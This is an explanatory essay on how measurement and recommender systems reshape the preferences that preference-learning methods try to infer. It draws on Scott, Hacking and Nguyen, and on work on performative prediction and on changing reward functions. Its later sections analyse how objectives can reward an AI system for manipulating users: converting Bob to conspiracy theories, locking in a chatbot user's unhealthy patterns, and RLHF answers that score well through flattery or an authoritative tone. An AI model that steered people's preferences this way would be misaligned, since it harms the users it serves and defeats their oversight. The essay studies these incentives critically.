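# How being measured by algorithms changes the preferences those algorithms try to learn

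## Preference learning and the categories it works with

Preference learning means inferring what people want from their choices, ratings or behaviour, so that a system can act on it. Social media companies use it to decide which posts to show, chatbot developers use it in training, and personal assistants use it to tailor their answers. These systems can't observe what a person wants directly, so they rely on records in a limited set of categories, such as clicks, viewing time, star ratings, choices between two answers, and profile entries. People often see these records too. Over time, a runner who sees her pace may come to care about speed, and a writer who sees his like count may come to care about likes. The system is then learning a preference it helped to produce, but standard methods treat that preference as if it had been there all along.

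### Where the data come from

Recommender systems learn from behaviour. Most companies keep the details to themselves, but X (2026) has published the code for its For You feed and explanatory notes. In the May 2026 version, a model uses a user's history on the site to predict how likely that user is to do each of fifteen things with a given post. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, which is positive for welcome actions, such as liking the post, replying, reposting, lingering on it or following the author, and negative for unwelcome ones, such as muting, blocking or reporting. The sum largely decides where the post appears. The general design predates this release. Twitter, as X was then called, was the first major platform to publish its engagement formula, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walkthrough of a later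 release of X's code, puts the number of predicted actions at about sixty.

Companies that train chatbots ask people more directly. An annotator sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. From thousands of these picks, engineers fit a reward model, a learned function that scores answers by predicted human preference. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook treatment, warns against reading the picks as ground truth. Annotators work under instructions and time pressure, reasonable annotators may disagree, and some reward a confident tone even when the answer is wrong.

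Assistants that remember their users take a third approach and keep a profile. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the June 2026 announcement of a new memory system for ChatGPT, describes a background process that reviews past conversations and writes a summary of the user. OpenAI's broad idea of a preference includes an instruction (never mention Stan again), a constraint (the user is vegetarian) and whatever follows from a fact about the user, so someone who lives near San Francisco gets suggestions for restaurants nearby. The Decoder reported that users can read and correct the summary under headings such as work, hobbies, travel and education, but OpenAI's help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, states that the summary may omit details that ChatGPT can still use.

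Users don't ask for most of what goes into such a profile. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), a study of ChatGPT's memory before the June change, examined 2,050 entries from 80 users. ChatGPT had created 96% of them unilaterally, and 52% contained psychological insights about the person. 84% were based directly on what the user had told it, so the entries were mostly faithful to the conversations. They can still give an incomplete picture of the person, since people talk to a chatbot about only some parts of their lives.

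### The Bradley–Terry model

To get from picks to scores, engineers need a rule that connects the two. The usual one is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A chosen over B) = logistic(r(A) − r(B)), where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here r is an option's score, which economists call its utility and machine learning researchers call its reward. If A and B have the same score, the person picks each half the time. If A is one point ahead, she picks it about 73% of the time, and if it is two points ahead, she picks it about 88% of the time.

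Engineers fit a reward model by running this in reverse, starting with the picks and adjusting the scores until the picks look probable. Each pair carries a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the answer the person chose. The penalty is about 0.13 if the model scored the chosen answer two points higher than the other, and about 2.13 if it scored it two points lower, in which case training pushes the scores the other way. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on differences in reward. Because only the differences count, adding ten to every score leaves every prediction the same, and a score of seven means nothing by itself.

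Anyone who uses the formula assumes that each option has a single number that does not change over time, so a person who compared A with B in March has the same r(A) and r(B) in June. The user also assumes that her choices reveal those numbers with some noise, which depends only on how far apart the numbers are. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds that preferences must be transitive, so that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, and that it must not matter which annotator answers. The guide acknowledges that real data often violate these conditions.

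Context also causes problems for the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the odds of choosing one option over another stay the same when a third is added. The slides for Stanford's course *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* give the example of academics choosing papers to review. A reviewer who sees an exceptional paper may then find a decent one mediocre, and a reviewer who has already reviewed two papers on a topic is less keen on another.

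People who work with the formula know that it simplifies. *From Approximation to Emergence* calls the model "deliberately minimal" and recommends it because it gives a simple quantity to minimise. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states that the fitted reward approximates preferences that nobody observes. Researchers in this field have written a lot about noise and disagreement between annotators. They have written less about the assumption that preferences stay the same over time, which fails if measurement changes what people want.

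### A runner and two routes

An invented example will help. A runner chooses each morning between two routes, one fast and dull, the other slow and scenic. She puts weight w on pace and 1 − w on scenery. Give the fast route one point for pace and none for scenery, and the scenic route the reverse. The fast route is then worth w to her and the scenic one 1 − w, which makes the difference 2w − 1. Multiply by 4, a number that sets how consistently she follows her own preference, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives

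P(fast route) = logistic(4(2w − 1))

Suppose w = 0.3, so she cares about pace but more about scenery. The difference is −0.4, four times that is −1.6, and the probability is about 17%. Over a hundred mornings, she takes the fast route about seventeen times. Someone who knew the formula and saw those hundred choices could work backwards to w = 0.3.

That estimate depends on the assumed value of 4. If the value is 2, the same seventeen mornings imply w = 0.1. A runner who mildly prefers scenery and chooses consistently produces the same record as one who strongly prefers it but chooses erratically. More data on these two routes can't distinguish them, so the analyst has to assume which kind of runner it is.

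Suppose her running app records pace but not scenery. An engineer who fits a Bradley–Terry model to her runs, with pace as the only feature, gets a coefficient of −1.6 on pace. The negative sign wrongly implies that she dislikes running fast, because the model leaves out scenery. Between two equally scenic routes, she would take the faster one about 77% of the time (logistic(4 × 0.3)), but the model predicts 17%.

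### Legibility

Governments have long described people in the simplified way that the app describes the runner. The political scientist James C. Scott, in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), used the word "legibility" for what officials gain when they replace complicated local arrangements with a standard grid that they can record and monitor from the centre. More generally, something is legible when an institution or a system can describe it in simple, standard terms and act on the description.

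Scott's model case is the scientific forestry that officials developed in Prussia and Saxony between about 1765 and 1800. The crown wanted revenue, and Scott says, admitting to slight exaggeration, that it cared about only one number in a forest, the yearly yield of saleable timber. Foresters sorted trees into five size classes, estimated the wood in each, counted a sample plot and drew up tables of how much to cut. The tables left out leaves for fodder and thatch, bark for medicine and tanning, fruit, sap, grazing, birds and insects. A seventeenth-century encyclopedia had recommended elm for pumps, coffins, hat-makers' blocks and healing wounds, but the tables recorded an elm only as a volume of lumber.

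The foresters then planted forests to match the tables, with Norway spruce or Scotch pine of a single age in straight rows. For nearly a century this worked very well by the foresters' own measure, with steady yields at low cost. But the new trees depended on soil that the old forest had built up, and when that soil was depleted, growth fell steeply. Trees of one age and species were also more vulnerable to disease and storms.

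Scott accepts that nearly any analysis needs some abstraction, and that the same administrative tools help provide welfare. But he worries about very narrow descriptions used by people with the power to remake what is described. He considers large companies as prone to this as states, though a company's simplifications must be profitable.

The features in a machine learning system play the same role as the forester's table. If a user regrets an hour of reading on X, or remembers one post for a year, the system records only the clicks and pauses that went with it. Rating scales also compress what people think. Three stars out of five can mean "beautiful but an hour too long" or "competent, already forgotten". An annotator who finds one answer more accurate and the other kinder still has to pick one, and unless somebody records her reasons, the reward model learns only from her choice.

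Newer software still relies on preset categories. X states that it has removed every hand-engineered feature from its ranking system and that a large neural network now learns relevance from each user's history. But people at X still chose the fifteen actions that the model predicts, and the weights on them, so the categories are now in the model's targets instead of its inputs. A written profile such as ChatGPT's is less rigid. It can record that someone prefers a quiet dinner to a crowded bar, which a log of clicks would hardly capture. It is still a selection, though, and a heading such as "hobbies" shapes what a person sees of herself when she opens it.

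### What people choose and what they want

Scott's forest is a limited comparison because trees don't respond to being measured, so the foresters had to do the replanting themselves. A better case for people, who do respond, is the French tax on windows and doors, which Scott describes in *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010). In the 1790s, the Directory wanted to tax houses by size, and an assessor could estimate size well enough by counting the openings from outside. Peasants then built and renovated their houses with as few openings as possible, which Scott says harmed their health for more than a century.

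The French peasants who built those houses very likely wanted daylight as much as ever, but they also wanted to avoid the tax. Their expressed preference (what a person clicks, rates, says or, in this case, builds) had changed, while what they wanted from a house may not have. An analyst who inferred their preferences from the houses would conclude that they no longer cared about daylight.

A person's behaviour B depends on her circumstances C as well as her state of mind M, which the Stanford slides write as P(B | M, C) ≠ P(B | M). For example, a reviewer who writes 800 words is not necessarily more thorough than one who writes 400, because the first may be a professor with a light teaching load and the second a postdoc writing at midnight after a sixty-hour week.

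How a question is asked can also change the preferences people express. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tests ways to change how people answer paired comparisons without changing the underlying rewards. In one illustration, a vehicle loses a point for every move, gains one for each coin and gains fifty for reaching a goal. An annotator compares two routes, one that has collected more points so far and one that consists of better decisions. She could sensibly prefer either, with the same view of what coins and goals are worth, depending on whether she thinks the question is about points so far or the quality of the decisions. The researchers tried displaying the relevant calculations, training people in a rule, and rewording the question. Each shifted answers towards the intended rule in at least some settings.

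When the runner's app shows more fast mornings than it used to, there are at least two possible explanations. Her running club may have set a speed challenge for the month, in which case w is still 0.3 and she will go back to running among the trees when the challenge ends. Or w itself may have risen. The pace record can look the same in both cases while the challenge lasts, and a model that assigns each route a single undated utility cannot represent the difference.

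The peasants wanted to avoid a tax, and Scott's account gives no reason to think they stopped liking windows. The runner's preferences, however, may change. After every run she sees a figure for pace and nothing for scenery. She might start out trying to improve her pace for fun and end up caring about the figure. This is close to what the philosopher Ian Hacking called a looping effect, in which people change in response to how others classify them. It is also close to what the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value capture, in which a simplified and usually numerical version of someone's values takes over her reasoning. If the runner does come to care about what the app records, what follows for her and for any system that learns from her choices?

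## Tracing how a category or score reaches the person it describes

The runner's app can change what she wants only if something in it gets back to her, and that can happen in more than one way. Suppose the app lists her as a "speed runner" on her profile, shows her pace after each run, suggests new routes, and asks her once a week how her running is going. Each feature could affect her preferences by a different series of steps:

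1. A label changes self-image and then action. She reads that she is a speed runner, begins to think of herself as one, and does what she supposes speed runners do.
2. A score draws attention and reward until it becomes the goal. She looks at her pace because it is the only figure there, friends congratulate her on it, and eventually a good run means a fast one.
3. A selected menu changes experience and then taste. The app suggests flat roads, so she gets to know flat roads and grows fond of them. She never finds out whether she would have liked the hills.
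4. An answer format changes how she words a wish. The weekly question allows "too slow", "about right" and "too fast". She would like to say that the canal was lovely in the fog, but she picks "about right", and by the next week she is already thinking of her run in those terms.

If the company deletes the label, the suggested routes stay the same, and a runner who has never opened her profile can still develop a taste for flat roads. The weekly question may change only the preference she expresses, but the label, the pace figure and the routes could raise w, the weight she puts on pace.

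### Labels and the looping effect

Ian Hacking's work on the looping effect is about labels. In *Making Up People*, a 2006 essay in the London Review of Books, he calls the people whom scientists classify "moving targets". The description changes them, so it may soon stop fitting.

One of Hacking's main cases is multiple personality. Around 1970 a few psychiatrists began to diagnose it, and more and more unhappy people showed the symptoms. Early patients had two or three personalities. Within a decade the average was 17, and large numbers became part of the standard description of the disorder. Therapists then tried to draw out more. Psychiatrists settled on early sexual abuse as the cause, and patients then recovered memories of it. In 1986 Hacking wrote that there could never be "split" bars, where people with the diagnosis would meet as gay people met in gay bars, but five years later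 he visited one.

Hacking analyses such cases in five parts: a classification, the people it classifies, institutions, a body of accepted knowledge, and the experts who produce and use that knowledge. Here the institutions included clinics, training weekends for therapists and television talk shows, and the accepted knowledge included the claim that 5% of the population had the disorder. He warns that the importance of each part varies from case to case. A profile page on a running app has a classification and people to classify, but little of the rest. Nobody meets every week with a runner labelled a sprinter to help her see herself as one. The label alone will probably affect her less than a diagnosis affected patients, unless other people also start treating her as fast.

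On Hacking's account, people may change to fit a classification or to resist it. His best-known example of resistance is gay pride, through which gay people took back control of a classification that doctors had medicalised. Khalidi (2010), in *Interactive Kinds*, contrasts multiple personality, where patients came to fit the label, with "child abuser", where some people reject the label and change their behaviour until it no longer applies. Similarly, a runner who dislikes being called a speed runner may slow down.

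### What the critics dispute

Hacking held that looping sets the human sciences apart from the natural ones. In *The Looping Effects of Human Kinds* (1995), quoted in Tsou's *Hacking on Looping Effects and Kinds of People* (2025), he argues that sorting people changes how they see themselves and behave. Experts then have to revise their classifications and theories, and "the classified change again, loop upon loop".

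Khalidi divides the loop into two arcs. In the first, people act on a classification, and whatever they have classified changes. In the second, the change leads them to revise the classification. He argues that the thing classified doesn't have to be human in either arc. For example, people bred the tamer wolves and in time had a new animal, for which they needed new names such as "golden retriever". Tsou gives marijuana as another example. After it became an illegal drug, growers moved to covert sites and produced much stronger strains, and botanists have had to revise their classification of cannabis to include them.

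Hacking replied to cases of this type that when people classify a bacillus as harmful and vaccinate against it, "it is the vaccine that kills, not our words". He added that microbes may adapt to what people do to them, but are not aware of it. Khalidi answers that words alone did not produce multiple personality either, since doctors had to spread the diagnosis and treat patients accordingly. He also denies that awareness is necessary, quoting Hacking's own observation that women refugees who speak no English may still acquire the characteristics of "women refugees" because others classify them that way.

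Cooper (2004), in *Why Hacking is wrong about human kinds*, denies that feedback makes human kinds radically different from kinds like copper or tigers. She grants that only people respond to ideas, but only bacteria respond to antibiotics, and Hacking would need a further reason to think that responding to ideas is a more fundamental difference. Khalidi does agree with Hacking that awareness speeds up the feedback. Breeders needed many generations to turn wolves into dogs, while a person who knows about a label can respond to it almost at once.

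"Looping" evidently covers several mechanisms, and an auditor needs to know which one is at work more than whether people belong in a different metaphysical class from dogs. If a label affects a user only because she knows about it, the company can stop the effect by hiding the label. Hiding it won't help if the label affects her through what the company shows her. The Cosmos Institute's *Making and Breaking Human Kinds* calls these two cases overt and covert classification. It gives the example of Twitter, whose settings listed the writer as interested in AI research, Arsenal and capybaras. The site could use those categories to arrange his feed whether or not he ever looked them up.

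Tsou also objects that Hacking conflates two claims. The first is that classifying people changes them, which Tsou calls classificatory feedback and considers very common. The second is that the classification must then change as well. That requires a significant number of people to change in a similar way, and by enough to alter what the category means. An HIV diagnosis changes a patient's life, but doctors don't have to redefine HIV afterwards. Depression is a mixed case. It has a common core across cultures, but patients in China more typically report headaches and dizziness, while Western patients more typically report guilt. Tsou thinks looping may help create such subtypes.

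For the app, this means asking separately whether the runner changes and whether the company's model then changes in response. If engineers retrain the model on recent runs, it will reflect her faster morning runs even if no one decides to revise anything. People may also be affected when the category stays the same. Jessica Laimann points out in *Capricious Kinds* that feedback can stabilise a kind as well as unsettle it, and that this too causes problems for knowledge. If people speed up because the app calls them speed runners, the label grows more accurate every month, and the engineers may take that as a sign that it was right from the start.

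### Scores and value capture

A person can change to fit a score while the score itself stays the same. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) begins with John and Shelley, who went on a long European holiday with one of Nguyen's relatives. They refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they had not met the day's Fitbit target. Nguyen guesses that they never consciously decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship. The step count was clearer than the other considerations, and they had no device that measured friendship. The anecdote is second-hand and Nguyen is guessing at their motives, so it illustrates the idea more than it supports it.

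His definition has three parts. Someone has values that are rich, subtle or still forming. Her surroundings supply an explicit version of one of them, typically simplified, standardised or numerical. That version, unmodified, comes to dominate her reasoning in the relevant part of her life. Using a number doesn't qualify if she still judges it by her own, fuller idea of what she values. For example, a person who wants to feel less stiff can aim for a daily step count, then drop the target if she feels no less stiff after a few months.

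Nguyen also describes a version, application capture, that leaves people's stated values unchanged. An academic may say throughout her career that she cares about truth and understanding, yet judge each of her articles by its citations and the rank of the journal. A simple survey of values would miss this, because the runner could honestly report that she runs for the scenery and still judge today's run by her pace.

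Nguyen suggests that people let a number take over partly because numbers are easy to take in, and people tend to trust what they take in easily. A single target also spares them from weighing one good thing against another, and it makes them easier for others to understand. A time over five kilometres takes less explaining than the canal in the fog. Outside rewards help but aren't essential. Nguyen cites the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry on the United Nations' Human Development Index, which its committee published with loud warnings that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. Governments still became deeply invested in their positions, although no concrete reward depended on them.

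People often buy a Fitbit because they hope it will change what motivates them. Nguyen argues that they are outsourcing their deliberation about values, which has a drawback even when they choose it freely. Following the philosopher Elijah Millgram, he thinks people find good goals by trial and error. They live with a goal for a while and treat interest or boredom as evidence of whether it suits them. Nguyen took up rock climbing with the usual aim of managing ever harder climbs, and was miserable. He then aimed for elegant movement on interesting rock, and flourished. Someone who adopts an institution's measure unchanged skips this adjustment.

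The measure is also hard to adjust, because a large organisation has to be able to understand it. Nguyen borrows an example from the historian Theodore Porter. People in England once measured land in hides. A hide was enough land to support an average family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor soil, and only locals could say how big it was. Distant officials could work with acres, but acreage doesn't show how many people the land will feed. Similarly, a Fitbit owner can accept or refuse the step count but can't control how the device counts.

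Nguyen's argument is limited. He does not claim that value capture is always wrong, he is undecided about whether it violates autonomy, and he thinks a fixed common target may be worth its drawbacks for vaccination or carbon emissions. The argument also applies best to people who would otherwise have looked for a goal that suited them. Someone who would not have looked may be better off with a crude goal than with none.

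In his 2026 book *The Score*, Nguyen asks why scoring systems spoil some activities and enliven others. A player can take up a game's goal for an evening and then drop it, but an employee cannot drop performance targets that way. In Science Friday's *We're All Being Played By Metrics* (2026), he recalls a pastor whose church kept a leaderboard of baptisms, and who found himself writing peppier sermons to raise his numbers. A listener to the same programme kept a spreadsheet to help him walk 300 miles of the Appalachian Trail in a year with his dog, and was delighted to become obsessed with it. Nguyen calls this the ideal story because the man was using the score to get the life he wanted. Obsession with a number is therefore not enough to show value capture.

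Nguyen's experience was closer to the pastor's. According to 99% Invisible's *The Score*, a podcast episode about the book, nobody told him to care about the ranking of philosophy journals, but everyone around him talked in those terms. He grew so bored with what he was writing that he nearly left the profession. He still catches himself worrying about his son's screen time, though his own screen time once rose sharply because he was reading two translations of Kant on an iPad.

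### Law school rankings

Nguyen treats whether value capture exists as an empirical question. His main evidence is *Engines of Anxiety*, a study of the US News & World Report law school rankings by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. As Nguyen recounts it, American law schools used to pursue different missions, such as academic research, corporate practice or service to a local community. Applicants read about the schools, visited them, and had to think about what they wanted from a legal career. Once the rankings appeared, schools whose missions weren't captured by the ranking formula dropped down the list and lost donations and student interest. Most schools changed their priorities to fit the formula, which gave most weight to incoming students' grades and test scores and graduates' employment rate.

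The administrators may have kept their old values and given in to pressure, like the French peasants with their windows. Nguyen thinks the applicants changed more deeply. Espeland and Sauder studied applicants' online discussions and reported that a majority seemed to care directly about rank. This suggests he is right, but employers care about rank too, so an applicant who wants a good job may well write the same post as one who has made rank her goal. Her choice between a higher-ranked school and one with better job prospects in the city where she wants to live would be stronger evidence.

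Many applicants also had no settled idea of what they wanted before they saw the ranking. Nguyen counts this as value capture too, because the ranking lets them skip the work of forming a view. This is a problem for preference learning, because an engineer trying to recover such an applicant's preference from before the ranking influenced her would be looking for something she had not yet formed.

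### Menus and wording

A menu of options can affect someone who never sees a label or a score. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) describes how a typical social media system narrows perhaps millions of items to about 500 that might interest a user, scores those, and rearranges the results for variety. The user chooses from what is left, gets used to some of it, and may learn to enjoy it. Those choices then help determine the next selection.

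Taste can grow in this way without harm. Nguyen describes a friend who taught him to hear what was thrilling in live jazz. He does not count this as value capture, because he later developed a taste that differed from hers. A recommender may make it harder for a listener to develop a taste of their own if it keeps recommending whatever they liked in the first month.

A system might also create a taste by misreading a pause. Brown imagines a user who stops at a video for twelve seconds, perhaps only because her spouse has started talking to her. If the system treats the pause as interest, it will show her more such videos. She may come to like them, and her viewing record would then make the system's prediction look correct.

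*Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026) cites an experiment in which predictive text led people to write shorter, more predictable image captions. In another experiment, people wrote with a language model that favoured one side of a debate, which shifted both their arguments and the attitudes they reported afterwards. Liapis and Panagopoulos distinguish such effects from Hacking's looping, because the software supplies new phrases and does not classify anyone. Most studies of this kind cover single sessions or small samples, so they don't establish whether adopting a suggested phrase leads to a lasting preference. It might, because some preferences form only when someone asks about them.

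### When a category helps someone understand herself

A category can also be accurate, and a person may learn something from it. The BBC journalist Ellie House noticed that Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters, and that Spotify had suggested a playlist described as "sapphic". She came to realise that she was bisexual. She had picked up an implied social label, which is a message about what kind of person someone is that they infer from what a system selects for them.

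Brown regards this as a gain in authenticity, which he thinks has at least two dimensions. One is acting on the desires a person endorses on reflection, which a smoker who wants to quit but keeps smoking fails to do. Brown thinks current recommenders hinder this because they rely on clicks and viewing time. The other is self-understanding, which he thinks recommenders can help with, much as a candid friend can. They may also detect things that a person never tells her friends.

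The philosopher Casey Doyle has argued against relying on algorithms for self-knowledge, using the example of a wristband that estimates its wearer's emotions from her tone of voice. If she relies on the band's estimate to say that she is angry, Doyle argues, she has given up making up her own mind. Brown replies that House did not defer to Netflix in this way, because she answered for herself the question that its recommendations raised.

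People can be wrong about why a system shows them particular posts. Brown gives an invented example. Farah, a progressive Muslim from a conservative family, sees a lot of posts aimed at conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative, and limits contact with her relatives. But perhaps the system chose the posts mainly because she lives in Whitechapel, a part of London with a large Muslim population. In that case she is avoiding her relatives to overcome a trait she does not have. Brown thinks an explanation such as "people like you viewed this" would not help her unless the company also said whether "like you" refers to behaviour or to location. He acknowledges that engineers cannot yet explain the most sophisticated recommenders this well.

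Giving users more control can hinder self-discovery. If Spotify had played House only what she asked for, she would probably never have come across the playlist.

### Adopting a category or recognising oneself in it

House describes something close to preference discovery, or learning through experience what one would already have liked. John and Shelley seem to have adopted a goal because a device counted it. The two can look alike to an observer because in both cases a person's behaviour changes after a system displays something. Several kinds of evidence would help distinguish them, though none is conclusive.

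Her earlier life is the obvious place to look for signs of the interest. Brown's other invented character, Hao, knew he was bisexual long before his feed filled with LGBTQ+ posts, so the posts cannot have given him the idea. But if a person had no earlier opportunity to show an interest, the lack of earlier signs is only weak evidence that the interest is new.

If Farah learned that the system chose her category because of her address, she would presumably drop her conclusion. Hao could learn the same thing about his category and still have good reason to think about what being bisexual means to him.

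Nguyen's work suggests looking at whether a person alters the category to fit herself. A runner who says she likes going fast, but only by the canal and never in company, has adapted the idea, while one who wants whatever the app counts as a better pace has accepted it unchanged. An auditor can also remove the label or score and see whether the interest lasts, although an adopted goal may persist out of habit. The best evidence would come from assigning labels or scores at random, as some experimenters have done, because people could then recognise themselves in a label only by chance.

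Recognition and adoption can also occur together. Hacking thinks there were no multiple personalities in 1955, but he considers it plainly false that there were no high-functioning autistic people in 1950. Those people could not yet live as high-functioning autistic people, understanding themselves and dealing with family, friends and employers in those terms. Someone could therefore recognise a trait she had always had and also take up a way of life that the category had made possible. The runner, for example, may always have been competitive but have got from the app the idea that competing is about pace.

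### A checklist for tracing the routes

An auditor can ask these questions about each label, score, menu and question in a product:

1. Who sees it? Include categories that only the company's software uses, if they affect what the user sees or how other people treat her.
2. What appears beside it? A figure for pace has more influence when there is nothing on the screen about scenery.
3. What does she gain by improving it? Money, rank and praise all give her a reason to change her behaviour while her values stay the same.
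4. What did the system remove before she chose? Keep a record of the discarded options as well as the ones she saw.
5. What was she unable to say? Compare the fixed answers with what users write when they have a blank box.
6. Does she judge herself by it? Ask users what they value, and ask separately how they decided whether their last session went well.
7. Can she find out why it applies to her, correct it and switch it off? Check again after a few weeks, because the Cosmos Institute essay reports that manual changes to Twitter's list of interests did not last long.
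8. Does her changed behaviour go back into the model? Note the date of each retraining, and which labels, scores and menus she had seen by then.

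## Working out what a system rewards when it assumes fixed preferences

Suppose the pace figure on the runner's screen does change her. Each week closes 10% of the gap between w, the weight she puts on pace, and 1. After t weeks her weight is

w = 1 − 0.7 × 0.9^t

which takes it from 0.3 to about 0.76 in ten weeks. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the chance that she picks the fast route on a given morning rises from about 17% to about 89%, passing one half in the fourth week.

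Now suppose the app contains a crude model that predicts the fast route every morning. The model stays the same, but its accuracy rises from 17% to 89% because she changes. The accuracy of a model that always predicted the scenic route would have fallen from 83% to 11%, even though that model described her far better when she installed the app.

If a company with a running app only wants to predict a user's runs, her changing tastes make that harder. But the app also acts on its predictions, so the company may get a better score by changing her tastes than by understanding them.

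### Predictions that change the outcome

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default charges her more interest, which makes default more likely. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that such effects made economic forecasting impossible, because people would react to any forecast they trusted. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a published forecast can still come true if the outcome responds to it without sudden jumps.

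The goal in ordinary machine learning is to find the model with the lowest average loss, or error, on a fixed distribution of data. Perdomo and colleagues let the distribution depend on the model. If D(m) is the data that people produce after a company deploys model m, then the performative risk of m is its average loss on D(m). A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model has a lower average loss on D(m).

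Their example of the difference is a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Say the forecast chance of heads is 0.5 + m, and the true chance is 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.2m. A forecaster who ignores her own influence sets m = 0.2 and announces 70%, and the coin then lands heads 74% of the time. She retrains and announces 74%, which raises the true chance to 74.8%. Further retraining settles at m = 0.25, where she announces 75% and the coin lands heads 75% of the time. That forecast is stable but not optimal. If she announces 83%, the coin lands heads only 77% of the time, yet her average squared error falls from 0.188 to 0.183, because the exaggerated forecast makes the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict.

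*Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of the field, splits performative risk into two parts. Learning lowers a model's error on people as they currently are, and steering changes people so that the error falls. For the runner, the crude model has an error of 83% on her original habits, which ten weeks of the pace display reduce by 72 points to 11%. If the company had hidden the pace figure and correctly predicted the scenic route, its error would have stayed at 17%. If the company judges by accuracy after deployment, it will therefore prefer steering. *Performative Power* (2022) makes the same point about firms in general, which can lower their risk by pushing people towards more predictable behaviour.

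The basic framework assumes that the same model always produces the same data, so it can't describe her gradual change, only where she ends up. It does explain why an engineer could look at the data and find nothing wrong, which is why Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers.

Calibration, a common check on forecasts, doesn't solve the problem. A forecaster is calibrated if the events she gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that one can always find predictions that are calibrated on the data they shape, even within many subgroups, but that such predictions can have the worst performative risk available. For example, if telling people that they have a 50% chance of choosing each of two routes leads them to choose at random, the forecast is exactly right for each person but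 doesn't help predict which route that person will take.

### Adding the person's changing preferences to the model

Performative risk measures how well a company predicts the runner, but not whether she is better off. To measure that, the model has to include her own evaluation of what happens and allow that evaluation to change.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, start from the Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential decisions. It has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a rule T for how actions lead from one state to the next, and a reward function R that scores each step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the aim is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward. Their Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP, adds a set Θ of states that the person's mind can be in:

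M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

Each θ in Θ has its own reward function R_θ, and T now describes how an action changes the person as well as the world. For the runner, S might include the weather and the condition of the paths, θ might be the weight she gives to pace, and A might be everything the app can display or suggest. Carroll and colleagues call θ a cognitive state because methods that learn rewards from behaviour also pick up beliefs, moods and biases. A change in θ may therefore mean that she has learned something rather than that she wants something new.

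In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing at each step. In his natural state, Bob gives 10 points to doing nothing and −100 to the conspiracy theories. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who gives 100 points to the conspiracy theories and −100 to doing nothing. If the system stops showing them, he returns to his natural state.

Natural Bob wants the system never to show him this material, even if he has become a conspiracy theorist, while converted Bob wants it always to show him the material. No policy is best by both standards, and the mathematics doesn't determine which standard is right. Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP with this property normatively ambiguous. They describe a second case with the same numbers, in which Diana is on the sofa and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She resents the nudge until she is moving, and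 then she is glad of it. Many people would side with Bob as he was before his conversion and Diana as she is after she starts exercising, though nothing in the two DR-MDPs distinguishes the cases.

Determining whether a system influenced someone also requires knowing what would have happened otherwise. Carroll and colleagues use an inaction baseline, which is how the person's reward function would have developed had the system done nothing. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) also measures changes in preferences against a baseline policy. An objective creates an influence incentive if every optimal policy makes the person's reward function develop differently from the baseline. If even one optimal policy leaves that development unchanged, there is no incentive in this sense. The definition includes side effects, so a system can have an influence incentive without any plan to change anyone.

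### Whose judgement current methods use

An engineer who assumes fixed preferences adds up R(s, a, s′) over the steps without asking which θ supplied the scores. The training data settle that question for her. Carroll and colleagues match common methods with three objectives, which differ only in the θ attached to R:

- Real-time reward scores step t with θ_t, the person's state at that moment.
- Initial reward scores every step with θ_0, her state at the start.
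- Final reward scores every step with θ_H, her state at the end, after H steps.

Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning come closest to real-time reward. They maximise engagement over a series of recommendations, and each click reflects the user's preferences at the time. For Bob, conspiracy theories earn −100 on the first step and 100 on each later step, for a total of 100(H − 2) over H steps. Doing nothing earns 10H. Doing nothing is better over two steps, with 20 points against 0, but conspiracy theories are better over three, with 100 against 30, and over ten, with 800 against 100. Over three or more steps, the best policy for real-time reward therefore converts Bob to conspiracy theories, even though he didn't want that at the start.

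A company comes closest to optimising initial reward when it learns a reward model once and then trains a system to maximise it over long conversations. This protects Bob if the company learned the model while he was in his natural state. But if it learned the model while Bob was a conspiracy theorist, the best policy keeps him one, and would convert him again if he returned to his natural state by chance. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. In a more realistic case, a therapy chatbot learns what Charlie wants while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and then encourages those patterns even though he would have come to question them.

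A system that serves only θ_0 can still have an incentive to change θ. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In their version, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy, but he does nothing about it. An AI assistant could motivate him. Once he lives as a poet, he hates it and rates each further step at −10. By his initial standard, the assistant should still get him into poetry and keep him there, so it has to change his preferences to maximise the original ones. Carroll and colleagues show that the result can be arbitrarily bad by his later judgement.

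RLHF resembles final reward if each word or part of a word the chatbot produces counts as a step. The annotator reads the whole answer and then judges it in whatever state it has left her. An answer can therefore score well by flattering her, sounding authoritative or leaving out something she would have objected to. Final reward favors converting Bob even in a single step, because it scores the result only by his new preferences and ignores his original objection.

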